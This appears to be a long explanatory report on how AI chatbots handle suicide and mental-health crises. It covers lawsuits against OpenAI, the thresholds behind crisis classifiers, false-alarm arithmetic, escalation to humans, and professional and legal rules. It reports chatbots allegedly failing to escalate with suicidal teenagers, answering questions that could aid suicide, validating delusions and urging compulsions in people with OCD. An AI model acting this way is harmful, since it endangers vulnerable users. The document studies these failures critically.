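One of the newest private cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. His father alleges that Mathias had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT since late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes a boy who liked art and photography and kept the peace among his friends. His father said the family had not worried about the technology, and parents who aren't worried have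 little reason to set up an alert.

### From a message to an alarm

Crisis detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how closely a message resembles examples of a category such as self-harm. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an action. Suppose the student's message "I can't see the point of going on" scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger an action, such as showing her a helpline number or paging the counsellor on duty, but a threshold of 0.5 would not.

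According to the Raines' complaint, 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. Over seven months, a 50% threshold would have raised an alarm about six times a week, and a 90% threshold about three times a month. If the figures are correct, even the stricter threshold would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to act. The software had recognised the subject well enough, but no suitable action followed.

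A score of 90% means that the software is confident the text belongs in the category, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. An essay on *Hamlet* might belong in the same category. The software can also underestimate risk. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a text was, so ChatGPT gave replies it should have blocked.

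A program that scores each message separately also cannot detect whether someone is getting worse. The Raines allege that flagged messages increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A counsellor would find that trend more alarming than almost any single message. Software can detect it only by keeping a count, which means storing sensitive information about the user.

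### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI's post also stated that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its training should have prevented. This risk applies to people who confide in a chatbot night after night, because their conversations grow long.

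Length would matter even if the model never got worse. Suppose that each reply in a dangerous conversation has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such reply in 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A model that replies well 99% of the time would therefore still fail most people who talked to it for that long. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, though, and one lapse may make the next more likely. The number of good replies, including referrals, is a poor guide to how bad the worst one was.

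OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT several times. It began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, as it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company believes these models apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult test conversations.

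OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a way of carrying warnings from one chat to the next. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes of earlier remarks that might matter in an emergency. ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns, and OpenAI deletes them after a limited time. If the student had written on Monday about wanting to die, an odd factual question on Wednesday might then get a more careful answer.

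This also adapts to the user, but it is narrower than a personality profile and expires, as a reading of someone's state should. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in conversations that have nothing to do with suicide.

### What can follow an alarm

| Action | Who must act next | Cost of a false alarm |
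|---|---|---|
| Give a helpline number | The user | Usually a moment's irritation |
| Switch to a safer model | Nobody | A slower or more cautious reply |
| Alert a parent | The parent | A worried family and perhaps a teenager who confides less |
| Alert a contact the user has named | A reviewer, then the contact | A stranger reads the chat and a friend learns something private |
| Bring in a clinician | The clinician on duty | Staff time, and a stranger reads the chat |
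| Send the police or an ambulance | The emergency services | A frightening visit, and less help for others |

OpenAI now uses the first four of these. ChatGPT gives the number of the 988 crisis line in the US and of the Samaritans in the UK. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026, and later announcements).

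Adults got a similar option in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can name one adult, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no transcript.

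This is much closer to a handover than giving a helpline number is, because a human learns of the danger even if the user does nothing. But the person who takes over is a friend or relative with no clinical training, and they may not see the message in time. The student's sister might be asleep when it arrives at two in the morning and not read it until eight. The option also helps only those who set it up beforehand, and someone who feels they have nobody to turn to may be unable to name a contact.

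None of these measures brings a clinician into the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. At the time, human reviewers could report imminent threats against other people to the police, but the company did not report cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy.

The Raines object that ChatGPT never ended the conversation. For an isolated person, a sudden refusal to talk could also be harmful, as Therabot's developers recognised. But if a chatbot keeps talking when no human is coming to help, it should at least refuse to provide anything that could help the user harm themselves, keep asking who they could be with, and not present itself as a replacement for human company.

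### A thousand false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). Among 100,000 users, that is 150 people. Assume a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it finds 90% of these people, and a specificity of 99%, which means that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else:

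- It finds 0.90 × 150 = 135 people and misses 15.
- It raises false alarms about 0.01 × 99,850 people, or roughly 1,000.
- Of its 1,134 or so alarms, 135 are true, which is about 12%.

In general, if p is the share of users at risk, the share of alarms that are true is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but for each person who shows signs of suicidal planning, 666 do not. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of those 666, it would raise more than six false alarms for every true one. OpenAI compares this to an accurate test for a rare disease, which still flags more healthy people than sick ones.

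Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The next table uses invented but plausible settings for the same 100,000 users.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 95% | 147 | 3 | 4,990 | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 135 | 15 | 1,000 | 12% |
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% |

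The best threshold depends on the action it triggers. For showing a helpline number, the low threshold is reasonable, since 5,000 people see a line of text they don't need and only three who need it miss it. For sending the police, the same threshold would be intolerable, and even the high one would send officers to more people without signs of suicidal planning than with them. An operator therefore needs several thresholds, with stronger evidence required for more intrusive actions.

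Staffing depends on the number of alarms rather than the number of true cases. If each alarm at the middle threshold takes five minutes to review, 100,000 users generate about 95 hours of review a week. Two or three people could do that in office hours, but keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes at least four full-time employees. Clinicians would need additional time to talk to the 135 people.

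At the same rates, the detector would raise about 10 million alarms a week on ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Reviewing them would take some 21,000 full-time staff. OpenAI's "small team" can manage its workload only because it reviews the most serious cases among people who have chosen to name a contact.

Human review also reduces users' privacy. In each week of the example, strangers would read the private conversations of about 1,000 people who had shown no sign of planning suicide. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert cited by eWeek, raised this concern about human moderation, though she also doubts that AI can recognise distress well enough to respond properly. Some users will write less openly if they know that someone may be reading, leaving the detector with less evidence of distress.

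Most chatbots check each message rather than each user, so the specificity in the example is harder to reach than it looks. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and someone sends 50 in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 5,000. Mistakes about the same person tend to repeat, so the true chance of a false alarm would be lower than 39%, and the allowable error rate would be higher than one in 5,000.

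In a service for people who are already unwell, more of the alarms would be true. If 5% of its users were suicidal, the same detector would correctly flag 4,500 people in every 100,000 and raise 950 false alarms, so about 83% of the alarms would be true. A counselling app therefore has good reason to keep clinicians on duty, even if OpenAI cannot review every ChatGPT alarm. But the operator has to measure the rate among its own users. OpenAI warns that its 0.15% figure, which comes from its own detection methods and covers only explicit signs, may change considerably as those methods improve.

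A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone reads the chat. The chatbot could ask the 1,134 flagged users directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Suppose their answers correctly identify 90% of those at risk and 95% of the others. About 120 of the 150 people at risk would remain on the list, along with 50 false alarms, so roughly 71% of the remaining alarms would be true. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them.

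This second check misses about 14 more people, some of whom would deny their intentions because they don't want anyone to stop them. A "no" from someone who has just described a plan should not cancel the alarm.

### How well chatbots recognise danger

In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and judged chatbots' replies against clinical guidance. In one test, the user mentioned having lost a job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide attempt. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then answered the question, without connecting it to the job loss.

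Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with less than 60% for the commercial therapy chatbots. The test was small and the models are now old. The researchers also designed the messages to be difficult, so chatbots would not fail this often in ordinary conversations. But people who feel ashamed of suicidal thoughts often hint at them, and OpenAI's 0.15% estimate leaves out anyone who only hints.

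In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels, according to how risky a direct answer would be. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which gave 9,000 replies.

None of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Many decisions about handover concern this middle range, because the clearest cases need little judgement. Gemini answered much less often than the other two, which avoids some dangerous answers but may leave a worried parent without basic information. The study used single questions, so it cannot show whether a chatbot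 would notice danger that builds over weeks.

Newer models do better on OpenAI's published tests. In October 2025, an updated version of GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Mental-health clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model in the Raines' complaint.

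OpenAI reported that its May 2026 changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 60%, and the first would be much safer for a user in danger.

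OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and built the grader that produced the automated scores. The clinicians' ratings also showed an improvement, but the rules themselves need outside scrutiny. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so 91% compliance with OpenAI's rules does not mean that 91% of the answers were right.

Results also differ widely between models, as the simulated conversations about delusions showed. A company that builds a counselling app on a small, freely available model cannot rely on OpenAI's results.

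All these tests measure what a chatbot writes. A perfect score would mean the chatbot gave the right advice every time. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine received such advice more than 100 times. To evaluate a handover, researchers would have to measure how many people in danger reached a human, how long that took, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Signs that call for a human

Some situations require a human however well the chatbot writes, but they differ in urgency. An injury needs attention within minutes, while someone who is slowly getting worse may be able to wait a few days for an appointment.

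| Sign | What a human can do that the chatbot cannot |
|---|---|
| An intention or plan to die, or a recent attempt | Stay with the person, make their surroundings safer and arrange an urgent assessment |
| An injury, or a suspicion that they have taken something harmful | Examine and treat them, even if they feel well |
| Voices that give orders, or a delusion that the person acts on | Observe how they behave, talk to people who know them, and decide with them about medication or a hospital stay |
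| Hardly any sleep for days, with great energy and reckless plans | Assess them for mania, keep them from driving and begin treatment |
| Sudden confusion | Look for a physical cause, such as an infection or withdrawal from alcohol |
| Fainting, rapid weight loss or refusal to eat or drink | Check their pulse, blood pressure and blood |
| Abuse, or a threat to somebody else | Find out what is happening, protect those in danger and contact the authorities |
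| Worsening despite treatment, or stopping a medicine suddenly | Review the diagnosis and prescribe |

In several of these cases, what the person types is misleading. Someone who has taken something harmful may feel fine for hours. A person with mania may describe the best week of their life. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock after two nights without sleep, and acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might respond with curiosity. A relative who saw this person would notice any pacing or shouting and could take away the car keys.

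Confusion and eating disorders need physical tests. A chatbot can ask a woman with anorexia whether she feels faint, but her heart may be in danger before she feels faint, and she may hide symptoms that would lead to treatment. Asking someone about abuse can be risky if the abuser reads their phone. A trained human can arrange a safe way to talk and judge when the law requires a report to the authorities.

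A counsellor on the phone cannot take a pulse either, but she can hear slurred speech, keep the caller on the line while a colleague calls an ambulance, and ring back if the call drops. Her duty to the caller also continues after the call ends. The counsellor on night duty could find out whether the student's flatmate is home, and go to the student's room or send someone.

The difference in the ability to contact other people is the least likely to last. ChatGPT can already message a trusted contact after human review, and a developer could connect a chatbot to the emergency services without such review. But with the detector in the worked example, about seven in eight calls would concern someone who had shown no explicit sign of planning suicide.

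## What professional bodies say a chatbot may and may not do

Organisations of psychologists, counsellors and psychiatrists broadly agree that a chatbot may assist treatment but should not replace a clinician. They agree less about what it should do in a crisis, how much it may remember about a user, and whether governments should ban AI therapy outright.

The most detailed guidance is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), published that November with the help of 15 outside experts. It covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health, with or without a clinician. It excludes regulated digital treatments, such as FDA-approved apps, so its warnings would not automatically apply to a chatbot that had passed regulatory review.

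### The 2025 advisory from US psychologists

The association's first recommendation is not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, though it accepts them as a "supportive adjunct" to an ongoing relationship with a therapist. It acknowledges early studies in which users of purpose-built apps reported less stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety. But those studies did not test general-purpose chatbots, on which the association considers the research too weak for strong conclusions.

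One of the association's reasons is that most chatbots miss cues a therapist would notice, such as posture, facial expression and the rhythm of speech. It also warns that users may feel they have a therapeutic alliance when the relationship is one-sided, and that many chatbots tend to agree with users when a therapist would sometimes challenge them. It considers chatbots' behaviour in an emergency "limited and unpredictable".

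The other seven recommendations concern dependence, privacy, misinformation, vulnerable groups, education, research and the funding of human care. The association gives different people different tasks:

- **Users** should tell their clinician which chatbots they use, avoid entering details that identify them, and watch for signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use.
- **Clinicians** should ask patients about chatbots, agree limits with them, and check whether a patient with anxiety or OCD is using one for reassurance.
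- **Developers** should keep reminding users that they are talking to a program, submit products to independent audits before release, and have people regularly review a representative sample of conversations.
- **Policymakers** should outlaw chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, require testing before children get access, and ban the sale of health data from chats.

The APA suggests that someone with social anxiety might use a chatbot to rehearse introducing themselves, provided they then practise with people. Its 2026 guide for the public also lists organising one's thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for appointments as suitable uses, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*.

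The guide also suggests that users customise the chatbot by telling it to challenge their thinking, which is meant to counter sycophancy. This may help a student who suspects she is being unfair to her tutor, but a man who believes the chatbot has chosen him for a mission is unlikely to ask it to disagree.

For crises, the association wants developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations and to build "rigorously tested crisis escalation pathways". These must at least give the user contact details for services run by humans, such as the 988 crisis line. A company could meet that minimum without any human learning that someone like Adam Raine was in danger. The association does not specify who should respond to an alert or how quickly, and it lists the proper role of AI in crisis care as an open research question.

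It also identifies groups at particular risk. Teenagers may trust a chatbot too much. People prone to delusions may find their beliefs confirmed, and isolated people may replace human company with a chatbot. People in poor or rural areas may depend on one more heavily because they have no other source of help.

### Personalisation and "mental privacy"

In its advisory, the association lists personalisation, agreeableness and constant availability among the features that can particularly harm vulnerable people. It thinks personalised avatars and warm replies strengthen the illusion of a human relationship, and it asks developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that the relationship seems less continuous. The advisory does not cover the Big Five or matching a chatbot's manner to a user's personality.

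A chatbot with little memory could not build a lasting personality profile, but it would also miss a worsening trend like the one alleged in the Raine case. Temporary notes such as OpenAI's safety summaries would be a compromise.

The association also wants a legal right to "mental privacy", which would protect data that AI can use to infer a mental or emotional state someone has not knowingly disclosed. This would probably include a neuroticism score derived from late-night messages and the output of a crisis detector that recognises suicidal intent behind a vague remark. The association also wants crisis detection, so lawmakers would have to permit the inference for safety and forbid its use for other purposes, such as advertising.

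The association asks for only one kind of tailoring, which is to people's digital skills and their understanding of health information. A developer can do this without estimating users' personalities, by writing plainly and letting them choose a simpler version.

A working group of psychologists raised a more basic objection in the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026). The society is a division of the American Psychological Association. The group calls an application "morally deficient" if it treats a patient as a pattern to classify rather than a person to meet. A diagnosis classifies people just as a personality profile does, and PreVenture's leaders group pupils by trait before teaching them. The objection therefore makes most sense against a program that acts on the profile and then ignores the person.

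The group also argues that better technology will not remove the need for a therapist, because a model has nothing at stake, however much the patient tells it. This is a weak argument against using a chatbot for exercises, since learning not to fear a racing heart may help a patient regardless of who or what suggests it. The argument is stronger for decisions such as whether to send a patient home or to hospital, because someone has to answer for them. The group insists that a qualified human remain responsible for these decisions.

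Human review is not a complete safeguard either. The group cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI still accepted subtly wrong recommendations from a language model. It advises psychologists to reach their own view before they consult a model. Clinicians who review alerts from a counselling chatbot could likewise read the conversation before they see the software's risk rating.

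### What counselling organisations permit

The American Counseling Association published its recommendations in January 2024, almost two years before the psychologists, under the heading *AI Can Support — But Not Replace — Human Counselors* (2024). In its *Recommendations for Client Use and Caution of Artificial Intelligence*, the association is stricter than the psychologists about crises, telling clients to contact emergency services, a crisis line or their healthcare provider and not to rely on AI at all. It also advises against using AI for diagnosis "at this point" and says a licensed professional should remain responsible for any decision made with AI's help.

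In March 2026, Olivia Uwamahoro, who co-chairs the American Counseling Association's working group on AI, repeated the warnings about crises and diagnosis in the association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026). The advice is clear for a client who already has a counsellor, but it doesn't cover what a developer should do when someone ignores it and writes to a chatbot about suicide.

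In October 2025, Britain's National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents more than 18,500 practitioners, set out six safeguards for developers. Its *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools* requires a tool to be limited in time, supportive, an addition to therapy, open about its limits, under the user's control, and able to bring in human help.

Some of these would rule out features that other developers value. NCPS wants sessions to have a clear beginning and end, not an "always on" chatbot, so that users have time to practise skills on their own. But Therabot's developers consider access in the middle of the night one of its strengths. If the chatbot is closed until nine, the student who writes at one in the morning will need a human service that is open.

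NCPS also says that AI should not create treatment plans. This would rule out much content tailoring, such as Therabot choosing exercises to suit a user's symptoms, unless a therapist made the choice. Users may still customise a chatbot themselves, because NCPS wants people to be able to adjust the level of interaction and turn features on or off.

Another version of the principles has a seventh safeguard, on consent. Users would have to opt in before a tool remembered anything about them, and the tool could never impose "interpretations, labels, or diagnostic framings" on them. No other text from these organisations comes as close to prohibiting inferred personality. A chatbot that rated a user "high neuroticism" without telling them would break the rule on memory if it stored the score without permission, and arguably the rule on labels too.

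NCPS's *Briefing Note AI and Mental Health* also argues that when clients and therapists misunderstand each other, repairing the relationship teaches clients to set boundaries and tolerate differences. If that is right, a chatbot that adapted perfectly to its user would give them less practice at this.

NCPS requires a tool to direct the user to human support in an emergency and, "wherever possible", to involve a live intervention service. This goes further than the American psychologists' minimum, although an operator with no staff could claim that a live service was not possible. In its submission to the UK's medicines and devices regulator, NCPS added that people may reveal trauma or thoughts of self-harm to a program sooner than they would to a person, and may then feel exposed with no professional to respond. NCPS wants operators to explain how they assess levels of risk.

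The UK's AI Expert Reference Group brings several such organisations together. According to NCPS, the founders of the training company Counselling Tutor started the group, with NCPS as a founding member. Its one-page *2025 Shared AI Charter for UK Counselling and Psychotherapy Organisations* has five principles: client-centred ethics, human connection, transparency, equity and continuing evaluation. Under the charter, trained counsellors and their clients decide together on the reasons for a treatment. Organisations with different views can easily sign it because it does not settle the hard cases, including what to do in a crisis. CPCAB, which awards counselling qualifications, has adopted it.

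The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) wants technology to "strengthen and complement human care and not replace it", as its chief experience officer, Ben Kay, said in *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026). BACP also supports informed consent and suitable ways to opt out. In *MHRA Consultation* (2026), its response to the regulator, BACP argued that developers should share legal liability when AI contributes to harm. It also pointed to a gap in the proposed rules, which would cover AI in healthcare services but not the chatbots that people consult on their own.

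### From caution to a proposed ban

The strictest position comes from Ireland, where three organisations of psychiatrists, counsellors and psychologists jointly published *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026) in March 2026. They represent 14,300 professionals, according to their press release, *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026). One of their reasons for a ban is that an AI therapist has no legal or ethical duty to alert others to a risk, and no ability to do so. A developer could add the ability, as ChatGPT's messages to trusted contacts show, but a legal duty would need legislation.

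The Irish organisations would still allow AI to provide information, direct people to services, handle administration and simulate clients for trainee therapists. They also accept "approved/regulated psychotherapeutic tools", so a chatbot with a regulator's approval might be exempt from the ban. But they write that AI cannot replace or "augment" therapists, which seems to rule out using an approved chatbot between sessions. Anyone drafting the law would have to decide which statement to follow.

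Psychiatrists in the US are more divided. In 2023, the American Psychiatric Association, which is separate from the psychologists' association, advised members to be "especially cautious" about recommending AI as treatment, according to *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*. More than 2,000 members answered the survey in its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), which reports their opinions and not the association's policy. Over half expected AI to be useful in treating depression (54%), anxiety (59%) and addiction (51%), but 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders. Tessa's dieting advice is some evidence for that last judgement. Most respondents also supported age restrictions (78%) and requiring FDA clearance for therapy apps (77%).

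In spring 2026, the American Medical Association wrote to Congress asking lawmakers to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review (*AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*). Healthcare Dive reports that the association also wants chatbots to recognise suicidal thoughts, and MedCity News (2026) reports that it wants to ban advertising on mental-health chatbots, especially to minors.

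The American Medical Association also wants companies to disclose whether any human oversees the chatbot, according to its *AI chatbots and mental health*. This would cost companies little and would be useful, because someone who writes about suicide may wrongly assume that staff are reading the messages and wait for them to help.

In the table, a dash means that the text has no specific rule.

| Organisation or text | Diagnosis | Crisis | Minors | Disclosure | Supervision |
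|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Chatbots cannot diagnose | Interrupt harmful conversations and give contacts for human help | Independent testing before release | Repeated reminders that the user is talking to AI | An addition to a therapist's care, with human audits of sample conversations |
| American Counseling Association | Not recommended | Do not rely on AI | — | The counsellor explains what a tool can and cannot do | A licensed professional stays responsible |
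| NCPS | No treatment plans | Direct users to human support and, where possible, involve a live service | — | The tool's limits and the approach behind it | The therapist's judgement comes first |
| *2025 Shared AI Charter for UK Counselling and Psychotherapy Organisations* | The counsellor and client decide on the reasons for treatment | — | — | Open use of AI | AI supports human relationships |
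| American Medical Association | Only after regulatory review | Recognise suicidal thoughts | Strict standards and no advertising | The user is talking to a machine | Companies disclose any human oversight |

### Members follow the codes, companies need not

A professional body has power mainly over its own members. The American Counseling Association's Code of Ethics requires its members to protect clients' confidential information, so a counsellor who pasted a client's story into an insecure chatbot could face a complaint. Much of the newer guidance on AI has less force than such a code. For example, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy states that its report is neither policy of the American Psychological Association nor a practice guideline.

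None of these texts binds OpenAI or the maker of a counselling app. *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025), which announced the NCPS safeguards, reports that developers of such tools in the UK need not follow any ethical framework or code of conduct. Health services could still require a supplier to meet the safeguards before buying its chatbot, and legislators can turn professional advice into law, as some US states have done.

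Even human therapists can avoid some of these rules. UK law does not regulate psychotherapy and counselling the way it regulates psychology, according to UKCP's *Statutory regulation of psychotherapy* (2026). The Professional Standards Authority accredits registers that meet its standards, but joining one is voluntary, so a counsellor who dislikes a register's rules can leave it and continue to practise.

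### What therapists hear from clients

*Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, the American Psychological Association's account of its April 2026 survey, describes both good and bad effects. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% reported that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% reported patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

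The psychologists also distinguished between patients. Just over half (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93% were concerned about others.

None of these percentages is a rate of harm. A psychologist who has seen one patient with delusions counts as much in the 15% as one who has seen ten. Suppose that each psychologist has 20 patients who talk to chatbots, and that each of these patients has the same independent chance, p, of developing delusions. The share of psychologists who see at least one case is then

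1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If p is only 0.8%, the result is about 15%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many such patients each psychologist had or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Only about 6% of the more than 22,000 psychologists the association invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to answer.

In Britain, 2,980 therapists answered BACP's annual survey in September 2025. Of those who worked with under-18s, 38% had clients who sought mental-health guidance from AI, and 19% reported that children had received harmful advice. Therapists described chatbots that encouraged children to diagnose themselves, supported avoidance or validated whatever the child felt. One therapist, Amanda MacDonald, said that some AI tools had advised people with OCD to continue their compulsions. Researchers have proposed that chatbots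 could cause this kind of harm but have not yet tested it, and these reports are a good reason to do so.

The American Counseling Association's figure that over 52% of "consumers" had used AI to diagnose themselves should be read with caution. The survey's respondents were counsellors and psychiatrists, and the Pew survey found that only one US adult in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support. The 52% more plausibly describes what counsellors had seen among their clients.

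Therapists also miss people at both extremes, because someone who feels better after a month with a chatbot may never book an appointment, and someone who gets much worse may not reach a therapist either. Polls of users include more of these people. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, many users found chatbots helpful, but 11% of those who had used one for mental-health support said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These figures are closer to a rate of harm, but they still depend on users' own view of the cause, and someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of the illness.

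### People with no clinician to turn to

A strict limit on what chatbots may do can seem unreasonable to someone who has waited two years for treatment. At the end of November 2025, 550,610 children and young people in England were on waiting lists for mental-health treatment, 53% of them for more than a year and 30% for more than two, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026). A child on such a list who is told to see a professional instead of a chatbot still has to wait for one. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private or safe outlet, for example because their home is unsafe.

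Lack of access explains only part of the use, however. The charity Mind commissioned a poll of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year, and 60% had done so instead of seeking formal support (Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026)). Of that 60%, 18% could not get formal support, 11% said the available support did not meet their needs, and 31% preferred AI. People who could not get support therefore made up about 11% of all users polled. The real share may be higher, because someone who expects a year's wait may never ask for help and may tell a pollster that they prefer the chatbot.

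Users' preference for chatbots is also a serious argument for using them. A chatbot costs little and does not look shocked, and users can shape it to their taste. BACP's *The big issue* describes a man who created a panel of imaginary therapists from different traditions and had them discuss his problems with one another. A professional body that wants clients to have choices needs a better reason to discourage chatbot use than its belief that therapy is superior.

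The organisations mostly reply that governments should pay for human care. The American Psychological Association calls it an "abdication of our responsibility" to put unregulated chatbots ahead of investment in human services. BACP wants the government to fund therapy in the NHS, schools and community centres, and Mind wants people to have access to same-day help in person. They may well be right about funding, but training therapists takes years, so this reply does not settle what someone who needs help now should do.

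Another reply is that an unsafe chatbot can do the most harm to people without a clinician, because nobody else will notice when it goes wrong. The Royal College of Psychiatrists similarly says that children should not have to check whether the support they get is accurate. It wants reliable national guidance that families can use immediately and for free. That would help a parent who needs information, but it would do less for a teenager who wants to talk.

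For people on a waiting list, the alternative to a chatbot is more waiting. The Therabot trial compared the two, and people using the monitored chatbot did better. A rule that permits chatbots only alongside therapy would have excluded most of the trial's participants. The American Psychological Association leaves room for an exception, since it asks researchers whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists. In a survey of its member psychologists, 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available.

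Therapists also have a financial interest in what chatbots are allowed to do. An article in a BACP journal is titled *Are we in danger of extinction*, and *Warning AI chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy* (2025), published for the Royal College of Psychiatrists, warns therapists that AI will probably replace them if they cannot work with it. Their evidence therefore deserves the same close scrutiny as a chatbot company's, though their financial interest does not make it wrong. The American Psychological Association also wants researchers to compare chatbots with established treatment, not just with waitlists, even though the results could favour chatbots over its own members.

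Some patients in human therapy do not improve, some get worse, and some meet a careless or exploitative therapist. A fair comparison with chatbots would count these failures too, although chatbots made many more mistakes than therapists in the small test of replies to signs of serious illness.

The professional bodies answer that therapists are accountable when they fail. A licensed psychologist in the US can lose the right to practise, and the law usually requires them to report a danger to the patient or to others. But this protection is incomplete. The American Psychological Association points out that in most US states anyone may use the title "therapist", and in Britain a client of an unregistered counsellor has no register to complain to. The argument is strongest where a therapist is present and obliged to act. Debbie Keenan, who works at a secondary school, told BACP that if a child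 spoke of suicide, she would have support in place before the child left her room.

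## Where the law requires a clinician: Illinois and the US device regulator

Some US states have turned professional advice into law. Illinois was the first to restrict what licensed therapists may delegate to AI, with an act that took effect in August 2025. Legislators passed it unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), the state department that licenses therapists and enforces the act. Illinois regulates who may provide therapy, whereas the FDA regulates products by their intended use, so an app can comply with one set of rules and still break the other.

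### What the Illinois act prohibits

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them.

Further rules apply only to the professionals. They may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and tracking clients' progress in anonymised data, and they remain fully responsible for the results. They may not allow AI to:

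- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication";
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting meant to address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The act's examples include offering empathy or reassurance to a person in distress. A clinic's chatbot would probably break this rule if it answered the student's message at one in the morning with "That sounds exhausting". Having staff read every message, as in the Therabot trial, would not make the reply legal.

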